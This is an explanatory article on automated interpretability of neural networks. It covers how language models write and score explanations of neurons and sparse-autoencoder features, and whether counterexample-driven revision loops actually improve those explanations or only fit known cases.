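# Revising automated explanations of neural networks with counterexamples, and the risk of ad hoc patching

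## How automated explanations of neurons and features are written and scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another neural network respond to. Each description is usually a short phrase for one small part of the network, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". These parts emerge from training rather than being designed by engineers, and a large network has hundreds of thousands of them. In 2023, OpenAI published descriptions for every neuron of a language model. It gave safety as its motive, reasoning that a model's internals might reveal biased shortcuts or deception that its outputs do not.

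Early systems mostly wrote each description once and did not revise it. Some newer ones search for inputs that contradict the description and rewrite it when they find one.

### Neurons, activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which transforms the model's representation of each token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one intermediate dimension of that feed-forward network. The neuron has a numerical value, called its activation, on every token. An explanation, also called a label or a description, states in natural language which inputs make the activation large.

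Neurons are awkward things to label. Many are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to two or more unrelated kinds of input, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons to hold them. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. An encoder turns the activations x into the long list f, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from f. In the basic version that Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, set out, training minimises

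‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in f, which penalizes activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry of f corresponds to a direction in the original activations. A "feature" is anything in the network whose activity on an input a researcher can measure as a number, which includes both neurons and these directions. SAE features tend to be easier to label than neurons, though Han and colleagues note that many still respond to several distinct patterns.

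Nobody can label all of these neurons and features by hand. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, and SAEs can have millions of features (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*). In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled the 458,752 neurons of one version of Llama 3.1 at about five cents each. The research group EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

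### The explain-and-score pipeline

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for most of these systems in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL in four steps. The figures in the first step come from the account by Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023).

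1. Run 60,000 text excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL, record every neuron's activation on every token, and keep the five excerpts in which a given neuron reached its highest values.
2. Give GPT-4 those excerpts, with the activation beside each token, and have it write a short explanation.
3. Give GPT-4 the explanation alone, together with new excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers call the model in this role the simulator.
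4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 when the two rise and fall together in a straight-line relation, and close to 0 when the predictions carry no information.

A one-shot explanation is one that is produced by the first two steps and never revised. The basic method is much the same three years later. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical pipeline as sampling text on which the feature is active, writing a description and simulating the feature from it.

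The choice of text in the third step matters because neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. Choi and colleagues later used twenty top-activating excerpts and five random ones. They included the random ones to lower the score of any description so broad that it predicts activity everywhere.

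The first results were poor. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) received an explanation that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI described most of those neurons as not very interesting. In the layer that Atkinson and Feucht single out, the average score was 0.147. The low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves, since no short phrase fits a neuron with five unrelated triggers. But a high score did not guarantee an accurate explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the same explanations and found high error rates even among the top 0.6% of neurons, whose explanations had looked most reliable.

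OpenAI also reported an early version of the procedure that later systems have built on. The team asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to an explanation, measured the neuron's activation on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the results. A counterexample is an input on which the measured activation contradicts the explanation's prediction, and a procedure that repeats this testing and rewriting is a revision loop. Revision raised the scores, but OpenAI does not give the size of the gain in its summary, and the scores were still correlations on a particular mixture of text. OpenAI also warns there that even a high-scoring explanation could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation and leaves out the mechanism behind it.

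### The scores in use today

Simulation scoring is still used, under the name "predictive accuracy". Han and colleagues compute it on held-out excerpts, which were not used to write the explanation, drawn from the high, middle and low ranges of the feature's activation. The simulator's prediction for each token is the average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. The score is the mean correlation between the predicted and real activations.

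Simulation is slow because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed treating an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier instead, and two of their tests are now common. In detection, a model reads the explanation and a handful of excerpts, then judges whether the feature is active anywhere in each excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens activate the feature. Each test costs at most a fifth as much as simulation.

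Fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label, linking verbs mostly in formal or descriptive writing, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. Someone who sees "is needed" marked in a sentence can agree that it fits the label, but the label gives little help in picking out the right sentences when nothing is marked, because linking verbs are everywhere and the label is vague about which contexts count.

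Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written by a language model from the explanation alone, that activate the feature. Han and colleagues count a sentence as a success when the feature's activation on at least one token exceeds half of its highest activation in the original ten top examples. *SAGE* popularised the measure for SAE features, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses it to test whether an explanation is causally valid. The measure is appealing because an explanation that produces no activating sentences is probably wrong.

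It also has a large blind spot. Suppose a feature activates on words for stringed instruments, such as "violin", "cello", "harp" and "guitar". A researcher has 40 held-out excerpts. Twenty activate the feature, of which five mention violins and the rest mention other stringed instruments. The other twenty do not activate it, though four mention flutes or drums. Three candidate labels might perform as follows.

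| Label | Generated sentences that activate the feature | Active excerpts the label covers | Inactive excerpts the label wrongly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "violin" | 10 of 10 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stringed instruments | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Musical instruments | 6 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The label "violin" gets perfect generative accuracy even though it misses three quarters of the cases. Every test sentence is written from the label, so none mentions a cello, and the omission doesn't lower the score. EleutherAI raised a related worry about a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Given only the broad label "stop", a model might write sentences with "don't" and miss the cases with "won't". A revision loop that narrows its label after each failure can reach a perfect generative score with a label that omits most of what activates the feature.

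Tests on existing text have the opposite weakness and can miss that a label is too broad. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If every test excerpt comes from the feature's active cases, the label "the word 'stop'" scores well. Adding random inactive excerpts helps only a little, because they are unlikely to contain "stop" at all. Paulo and colleagues note that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of text. To show that the label is too broad, a test needs inactive excerpts that resemble the active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds up to 50 inactive excerpts per feature in which a different feature, with a similar direction, is active.

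### Why top-activating examples mislead

Problems also arise before scoring, when the explanation is written, because the explaining model sees only the excerpts on which the feature was most active.

Such a sample contains no negative cases. Five excerpts in which a neuron activates on "stop" after "don't" are equally compatible with "the word 'stop'", "negative commands" and "'stop' after 'don't'". Only a "stop" that doesn't activate the neuron could rule out the first. Leo Gao, who found a "don't stop" neuron during the OpenAI project, was also the first of the team to notice that the explanations were too broad, according to the paper's credits. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) still lists overly broad explanations among the field's main problems. Han and colleagues give an example from Neuronpedia, a public database of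 features, which described one feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". When they tested it, the feature responded to "can't" but had zero activation on "won't" and "don't".

The sample also comes from the top of the feature's activation range, which can make a label too narrow. In Paulo and colleagues' study, an explaining model that saw only the top examples for one feature labelled it as being about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range showed that the words "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" also activated it. The wider label based on these examples scored 0.93 on detection, and the narrow one scored 0.74. Parkhamchuk and Payne report in *Automating interpretability with agents* that the lower ranges contain more than 98% of all activations and are much noisier than the top examples.

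Sampling examples from a feature's whole activation range, instead of using only the top examples, improves scores on average, but it can also obscure a real pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, Paulo and colleagues got a clear label from the top examples, with a detection score of 0.89. The wider sample produced a confused label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely above guessing. The usual compromise is to combine top examples with examples from across the range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to ten top excerpts and five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero range, takes the test excerpts from separate articles, and has two language models test each other's labels. Some work still uses top examples alone. Choi and colleagues did so while acknowledging that behaviour of interest sometimes depends on weaker activations, and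 *SAGE* starts its revision loop from ten top examples.

### Circuits, and the question of better explanations

Researchers also propose and test explanations of circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers traced it by hand and gave each group of its components a role. Feldhus and Kopf regard the fully automatic description of arbitrary circuits as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that a component deep in a circuit may have no clear set of inputs that activate it. When EleutherAI ran its labelling pipeline over the features of one circuit, a feature near the end was active on function words and punctuation with nothing in common, but it made words like "she" and "her" more likely to come next. An explanation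 of that feature has to describe its effect on the output, and a fair test has to change the feature's activity and check how the output changes.

Whether an explanation describes a neuron, an SAE feature or a circuit, it is hard to tell if a revision has improved it or only made it fit more of the known cases. Suppose a loop tests the stringed-instrument feature on the sentence "She tuned the banjo", measures no activation, and changes the label to "stringed instruments, except banjos". Unlike the old label, the new one fits every known case. The exception may mark a real boundary in what the network has learned, but it may equally reflect a quirk of that one sentence. If it does, another sentence about a banjo might activate the feature, or one about a ukulele might fail to, and the label would need a second exception. Agreement with the known cases cannot distinguish between these possibilities,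 because the loop wrote the new label to fit those cases. What other evidence would show that a revised explanation is better?

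## What counts as a counterexample, and what the search can miss

The banjo sentence counts against the label "stringed instruments" because the label predicts activation and the feature does not activate. Let h(x) be the explanation's prediction for a text x, which is 1 if x fits the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. Let a(x) be the feature's activation on x, usually its highest value on any token. To compare a yes-or-no prediction with a number, we choose a threshold t and count the feature as active when a(x) > t. A counterexample is a text on which the prediction and the thresholded activation differ.

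A false positive, where h(x) = 1 but a(x) ≤ t, means the explanation covers too much, so the natural repair is to narrow it. A false negative, where h(x) = 0 but a(x) > t, means the explanation leaves something out, so the natural repair is to widen it.

### How the threshold creates and removes counterexamples

Suppose the stringed-instrument feature has a highest recorded activation of 10, and a researcher tests the label on five sentences.

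| Sentence mentions | Label predicts | Activation | t = 0 | t = 2 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a violin | active | 9.0 | agree | agree | agree |
| a guitar | active | 4.1 | agree | agree | false positive |
| a ukulele | active | 1.3 | agree | false positive | false positive |
| an archer's bowstring | inactive | 2.6 | false negative | false negative | agree |
| a flute | inactive | 0.4 | false negative | agree | agree |

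The label makes two errors at every threshold, but it looks too narrow at t = 0 and too broad at t = 5. Raising t never makes an inactive text active, so it can only remove false negatives and add false positives. A revision loop will therefore tend to narrow its labels if the threshold is high and widen them if it is low.

Researchers have not settled on a threshold. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses zero, so any activation above zero counts. The generative-accuracy test uses half of the feature's highest activation, which would be 5 here.

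Any single threshold also discards information about how strongly a feature activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows this with 80 artificial features, each with a correct explanation and a rival. Both explanations predict that the feature is active in the same scenes, but the rival reverses which scenes activate it most. The paper's own scoring rule beat yes-or-no detection by 0.42 at telling the two apart, but beat a rule that uses coarse grades of strength by only 0.12, so most of the larger gap seems to come from ignoring strength altogether.

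### The 2023 audit and what followed

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* was an early attempt to look for both kinds of error systematically. The researchers sampled 300 of OpenAI's explanations from the roughly 1,700 that, by their count, had scored at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one in a sentence. To find false negatives, they searched a corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the explanation. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but inactive on one about Thursday. It was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

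On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the texts that fit their explanations (the precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the texts that activated the neurons (the recall). Within this group, a higher OpenAI score did not indicate a more accurate explanation, since the score's correlation with a combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1. The audit also included tests that swapped neurons' values in the middle of simple tasks, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". These tests produced no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts named in their labels.

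OpenAI's sampling of test text partly explains how such labels could score so well. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's scoring used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones, so the error shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a share p of excerpts contain it, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If p is one in a thousand, the test misses the error 99.5% of the time, even though one of the two years in the label is wrong.

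Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested which scores can detect such errors. They altered correct labels by either deleting half of the cases covered or adding wrong ones, then checked whether the score fell. Only five of 18 scores passed both tests. Correlation was one of the five, but it failed on the mixture of top and random excerpts that OpenAI had used.

Random inactive text is still common. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses ten random inactive sentences per feature. *DECODE* (2026) notes that activating examples alone cannot show whether an explanation is specific to them, but it also draws its inactive examples at random.

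### Where test cases come from

Most methods of finding test cases select only texts that fit the label, only texts that don't fit it, only texts that activate the feature, or only texts that don't activate it. Each method can therefore expose only one kind of error.

| Source of test text | Can expose | Cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes text to fit the label | False positives | False negatives, because every text fits the label |
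| A corpus search finds inactive near misses | False positives | False negatives, because the feature is inactive throughout |
| A corpus search finds active text | False negatives | False positives, because the feature is active throughout |
| A researcher inserts tokens into text outside the label | False negatives | False positives, because no text fits the label |
| A model paraphrases active text and keeps its meaning | False positives, if the label is about meaning | False negatives, because every text still fits such a label |

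Text that a model writes from the label is easy to produce, and it works well when the label is badly wrong. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labeled as web development instructions. Text written to match that label did not activate the feature, because it responds to code in the programming language Dart. The method is weaker against subtler errors because it tests only the examples the model happens to write. A model asked for fifty sentences about stringed instruments might write only about violins and guitars, leaving banjos untested.

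Near misses taken from a corpus, such as a sentence about a bus stop for the "don't stop" feature, don't depend on the writer's imagination. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warned that overly broad labels become a bigger problem as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. It also found that measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was too expensive.

Ma and colleagues address the problem by choosing inactive sentences that are similar to active ones. These close negatives falsified explanations more effectively and exposed a bias in existing tests. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) describes it as a bias towards recall, which lets overly broad labels score well. Ma and colleagues also split each explanation into components, to allow for features with more than one meaning, and used a tree-based explainer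 to refine it over several rounds. They report that both changes improved the explanations.

Many features can still share a label after testing with close negatives. McCann examined 722 features labelled by human experts and found only 235 different labels, with "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. McCann proposes comparing a feature with its nearest neighbours, using texts that activate one but not the other. If a text with plural nouns activates only the neighbour, it is a false positive for the feature's own label. Neither this method nor any other search for counterexamples can distinguish two features that are active on exactly the same texts.

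Paraphrases can also expose a problem that may lie in the feature rather than in its explanation. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a related method that needs no label. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and measured how many also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

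Human raters who didn't know which texts were which judged 79% of the failing texts indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating excerpts, so poor imitation doesn't explain the failures. If people can't tell the failing texts from the active ones, rewording the label is unlikely to help. One known cause of such failures is absorption, in which a general feature (e.g. mathematics) stays inactive because a more specific one (e.g. algebra) is active instead.

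### The search for reasoning features

Several teams have looked for signs of reasoning inside language models by finding SAE features that are more active on text containing step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026) tested such features with inserted tokens and with paraphrases. It covers 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a dataset. In the main experiments, the researchers took up to 1,000 texts of each type and kept the 100 features that best separated the two types.

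To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a feature could not respond merely because a few associated tokens were present. It also had to stay inactive on text with the style of reasoning but not the substance, and still respond to a paraphrase that kept the reasoning and changed the wording.

For the token test, the researchers inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary 64-token passages. They compared the feature's average activation on 500 altered passages and 500 unaltered ones. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features responded. These figures include some small effects, because a shift of 0.2 standard deviations counted as a weak response, while a strong one required 0.8. Of the 100 features, 23 responded strongly in the configuration with 45%, and about 60 did in the two with 90%. The researchers also tried eight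 ways of inserting tokens and used the most effective one for each feature, which made finding a response more likely.

They passed up to 20 of the remaining features in each configuration to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting, then wrote ordinary text containing the pattern and paraphrases of reasoning text without it. An ordinary text counted against the feature if its activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted only if its activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Leaving the range between them out keeps borderline cases from counting as failures. (The paper calls the ordinary texts false positives and the paraphrases false negatives, because it treats the feature as a detector of reasoning. As errors of the label "reasoning", they are the reverse.)

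None of the 248 features in the main experiments survived. One was active on a passage that begins "First, I should consider the division itself" and works out how to share 17 candies between two children. It was inactive on a paraphrase that kept the arithmetic but removed the first-person planning. It was active on instructions for assembling a bookshelf, written as "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece". Gemini concluded that the feature detects first-person planning language.

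The paper suggests that SAEs might favour such cues because of the penalty λ‖f‖₁ in their training. In its simplified model, the penalty shrinks every entry of f by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Suppose λ/2 is 0.3. A recurring cue such as the word "wait", with strength 1 in a single direction, is reduced to 0.7. If everything else about reasoning also has a total strength of 1 but is spread over 100 directions, each has a typical size of 0.1, and nearly all of it is set to zero.

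One objection is that almost any single feature would fail criteria this strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind of counterexample per round, and the search stopped once it had found three of each kind. Even a good feature that stays active on 90% of paraphrases would have about an 89% chance of failing at least three times in 50 attempts.

The speed of the search weakens this objection. Among the features for which the paper reports the number of rounds, three quarters yielded their counterexamples within two rounds, which is ten attempts of each kind. The 90% feature would have only a 7% chance of failing three times in ten attempts, so most of the candidates were much less reliable than the 90% feature.

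The researchers respond by limiting their conclusion. They reject the claim that one of these features alone represents reasoning, but leave open that some features combine verbal cues with aspects of reasoning, or that reasoning is spread across many features. This seems right, since a strict test is appropriate for a strict claim, but the result provides little evidence for or against weaker claims, such as that a feature contributes to reasoning.

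Some of the counterexamples are also open to dispute. Working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for the pre-drilled holes is arguably reasoning. If so, the text fits the label, and the feature's activity on it is not an error. The paraphrases are better evidence, because the candy problem requires the same division however it is worded.

### What a counterexample refutes

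As the bookshelf text illustrates, a counterexample shows that a prediction and a measurement disagree, but the comparison depends on more than the label. The threshold may be wrong, the judge model may have misapplied the label, or the feature may have several meanings while the label describes only one.

The threshold is the easiest to check, because the researcher can repeat the comparison at other values without running the network again. The ukulele, with an activation of 1.3, is no longer a counterexample at t = 1. A text that fits the label but has zero activation is a counterexample at any threshold of zero or higher.

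Checking the judge takes more work because the prediction h(x) comes from a model that reads the label and the text, and labels are often vague. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* notes that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000. The paper reports that a manual check found over 95% of its test sentences valid, and that ambiguous ones were thrown out. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, which GPT-3.5 judged poorly because it doesn't see individual letters.

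How researchers build a test can also make the judge's score uninformative. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia. The active excerpts were 17 tokens long, usually with the peak activation in the middle. A rule that gave the answer "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the explanation, had an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over active and inactive examples. The language-model judges scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software. If the marks in inactive examples are placed at random, the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880.

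The judges rarely followed this shortcut in the 16 cases per judge where it gave the wrong answer, so there is little sign that they used it. But if a rule can pass a test without the explanation, passing that test is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

A useful control is to give the judge the wrong label. On excerpts without the position cue, one model that Chen tested scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so its predictions did depend on the explanations. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) also scores each feature with another feature's description, and has the judge score the same test twice to see how much its answers vary. A text shouldn't prompt a revision if the judge's verdict on it doesn't depend on the label, or varies between runs with the same label.

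Neurons often have more than one meaning. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, split explanations into separate conditions and grouped the similar ones. They found an average of about 2.2 to 2.5 meanings per neuron in two models and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, though the exact numbers depend on how the method draws its groups. When a neuron has two meanings, a false negative may call for a second label, and widening the first to cover both could make it too vague to be useful. Multiple meanings can also lead to false positives. If a feature responds only to violins and guitars, as two separate triggers, an explaining model may label it "stringed instruments", which also covers instruments that don't trigger it.

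The banjo sentence passes the first two checks. The feature's activation on it was zero, so the conflict with the label remains at any threshold above zero, and any competent judge would agree that a banjo is a stringed instrument. So either the label "stringed instruments" is wrong as it stands, or the feature is one that misses some texts for no reason a person can see.

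## Whether revision loops improve explanations: the measured results

After the banjo test, a revision loop would rewrite the label "stringed instruments" and test the new version. Several research teams have compared labels revised this way with one-shot labels. The gains they found range from large to none and depend heavily on how they scored the labels.

Some of the earliest revision loops came from vision research. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) lists MAIA (2024) among the first agents for interpreting neurons. An agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses software tools to carry them out. MAIA generates and edits images, measures how a neuron in a vision network responds, and revises its explanation of the neuron.

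A later vision agent, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), adds a test of its own conclusions. In one example, it concludes that an image classifier recognises suits more readily in corporate settings. It then tests the classifier on new images with and without such a setting, and starts a new round of hypotheses if the conclusion fails.

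### Large gains on one test, small gains on another

SAGE, the system that Han and colleagues built for SAE features, divides the work between four roles, all played by GPT-5. An explainer reads the ten texts that most activate a feature and proposes four explanations. A designer writes a text that should activate the feature if a given explanation is right, and an analyzer compares the measured activation with that prediction. A reviewer weighs the results and, at the end, combines the surviving explanations into one. Each test has one of four outcomes:

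- **Accept:** the text activates the feature strongly, and the explanation stands.
- **Reject:** repeated tests fail, and SAGE drops the explanation.
- **Refine:** the text activates the feature partially, and SAGE rewrites both the explanation and the text.
- **Refute:** the result contradicts the explanation, but SAGE keeps it and writes a different text to find out why (so this outcome, despite its name, can save a hypothesis).

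Han and colleagues tested SAGE on 120 features, ten chosen at random from each of four layers in three models. They compared its labels with one-shot labels from Neuronpedia's pipeline. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same top examples, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loop fairly well. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Model | Generative accuracy, one-shot | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, one-shot | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
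|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Generative accuracy rose in every layer, by between 29% and 458%. The percentages exaggerate the differences between layers, because the largest gain, from 0.12 to 0.67, began at a very low starting point. Predictive accuracy, which is measured on held-out text, rose by only 0.07 on average and stayed at 0.65 in one layer of Qwen3-4b. With ten features per layer, one feature can change a layer's average generative accuracy by up to 0.1, so the overall averages are more reliable than the figures for any one layer.

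Han and colleagues conclude that both methods describe known activation patterns adequately, but that SAGE's labels better capture what causes the activation. SAGE's advantage may instead arise because generative accuracy repeats the test used in its revision loop. SAGE keeps an explanation when text written from it activates the feature, so the remaining labels should do well on more text of the same kind, even if they omit much of what the feature responds to.

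Predictive accuracy may also understate a real improvement, because the held-out excerpts probably contain few near misses. If so, correctly narrowing "negative contractions" to "can't" would barely change the score. Testing SAGE's labels on Ma and colleagues' close negatives would help show how much of the gap is due to each cause.

To label a neuron in a vision model, Zaigrajew and colleagues' system LINE starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet categories, the five that best match the neuron and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, Llama 3.1 8B reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label. An image generator then makes five pictures of the label, and the label's score is the neuron's average activation on them. For one neuron, this process replaced "pool table" with "weightlifting". On average, a label proposed by the language model scored higher than the starting categories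 for 25% of neurons. In a longer run of 20 rounds, the best score rose quickly until round five or six and levelled off after about 15. The best score could not fall, because LINE always returns the best label found so far.

LINE scores much higher than DnD, a single-pass method, on a benchmark that also uses generated images. The benchmark measures how reliably pictures of the label activate the neuron more than control pictures do. A second measure correlates the neuron's activation on real images with a separate model's judgement of how well each image fits the label. LINE has the highest average correlation across all six networks tested, but a bug affected DnD on two of them. On the other four, LINE averages 0.95 on the benchmark against DnD's 0.83, but their average correlations are nearly the same, at 0.056 for LINE and 0.058 for DnD. A large gain on generated images therefore need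 not carry over to real ones. The two systems differ in more than the revision loop, so these results don't show that revision had no effect.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a newer agent, DAFI, beats SAGE by 13.1 percentage points on a score for how well an explanation captures the inputs that activate a feature. Both agents revise their explanations, so the result does not show how much either gains from revision.

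### Revision guided by scores

A loop can also revise explanations without using individual counterexamples. In NeuronScope, which Liu and colleagues designed for neurons with several meanings, GPT-4o receives the earlier versions of an explanation and their scores, but not the texts on which they failed. It writes eight new versions in each round, and the system keeps the one whose predictions correlate best with the neuron's activations on held-out text.

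Liu and colleagues tested NeuronScope with and without its revision stage, using 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. Revision raised the correlation in all 12 layers, by about 0.05 to 0.10. Some of that gain may come from choosing the best of many attempts, since the paper describes no separate set of text for the final score. In a smaller test on 20 Llama neurons, the scores levelled off after about five rounds, but the test ran for only five rounds, so it is weak evidence that further revision would not help.

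*SAEExplainer* uses activation scores to improve the model that writes the explanations. The model takes a feature's direction as input and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then proposes several labels for each feature in a new set, and another language model writes texts to match each label. The label whose texts produce the highest activation becomes a good example, and a plausible label that scored clearly lower becomes a bad one. The researchers train the model to prefer the good examples, then repeat the process with labels from the improved model.

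The test used features that the system had not seen, and the system labeled them without any revision, so its gains cannot come from adding exceptions for each feature's known failures. In all six combinations of model and layer, its labels had higher generative accuracy than Neuronpedia labels written by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 3 to 9 percentage points over the better of the two. In an experiment on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, most of the improvement came in the first round of training on activation scores.

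The training still rewards labels for producing activating text and does not penalize them for leaving out other text that activates the feature. One label's generative accuracy rose from 0 to 1 after it changed from "references to naval ships and their specifications" to a label about shipbuilding and commissioning, "particularly for ships of the Royal Navy". The old label was clearly too broad, but a perfect score does not show whether the feature also responds to ships of other navies.

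### InterpAgent and the chance of winning by luck

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests a revision loop on far more features. Its system, InterpAgent, checks each label by writing 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. These prompts can reveal both kinds of error, but they are unlikely to include activating text on a subject far from the label.

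InterpAgent then computes seven scores. Two are versions of detection and fuzzing. Two others, a significance test and an effect size, measure how much the feature's activations differ between the two groups of prompts. Two compare how closely active and inactive texts fit the label. The last is a language model's overall rating of the label. The system ranks the competing labels on each score and averages the ranks. It uses the weakest scores to guide the next revision, and stops early if the leading label stays the same and new tests produce no counterexamples.

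In the main experiment, a model wrote one original label and up to four revisions for each SAE feature. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently outperforms one-shot labeling.

But there are four revisions and only one original. If all five labels were equally good and noise decided the ranking, each would come first 20% of the time, so a revision would come first 80% of the time. The paper's detailed results show the percentage of the time that each label came first.

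| Model and layer | Features | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
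| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

With Claude and Gemini, the original label won about as often as expected by chance (20%). Claude's figure was slightly lower, at 16.7%, but with only 60 features, chance alone would typically move it by about five points. With GPT-4o mini, the original won much more than 20% of the time, and more often than any single revision. If 20% is the right baseline, GPT-4o mini's revisions usually made the labels worse.

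However, the 20% figure assumes that the five labels' scores vary independently. The four revisions may be near-copies of one another, with scores that rise and fall together. If revision made no difference and all four revisions always received the same score, the original would win 50% of the time. If revision made no difference and scores were normally distributed, the original would win about 29% of the time if the revisions' scores had a correlation of 0.5, and about 37% if it were 0.8. All five runs show a gain from revision when compared with 50%, but none clearly does when compared with 20%.

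One of the paper's examples suggests that nearly identical labels can receive very different effect sizes. The original label said the feature responds to expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly in technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that it responds to informal French. They differed only slightly in wording and had identical detection scores, but their effect sizes were 2.53, 2.24, 1.39 and −0.72, so their order seems to depend heavily on noise. Their shared advantage over the original is easier to believe, since the original label didn't mention French. In another example, where the feature had several meanings, all four revisions ranked below the original label.

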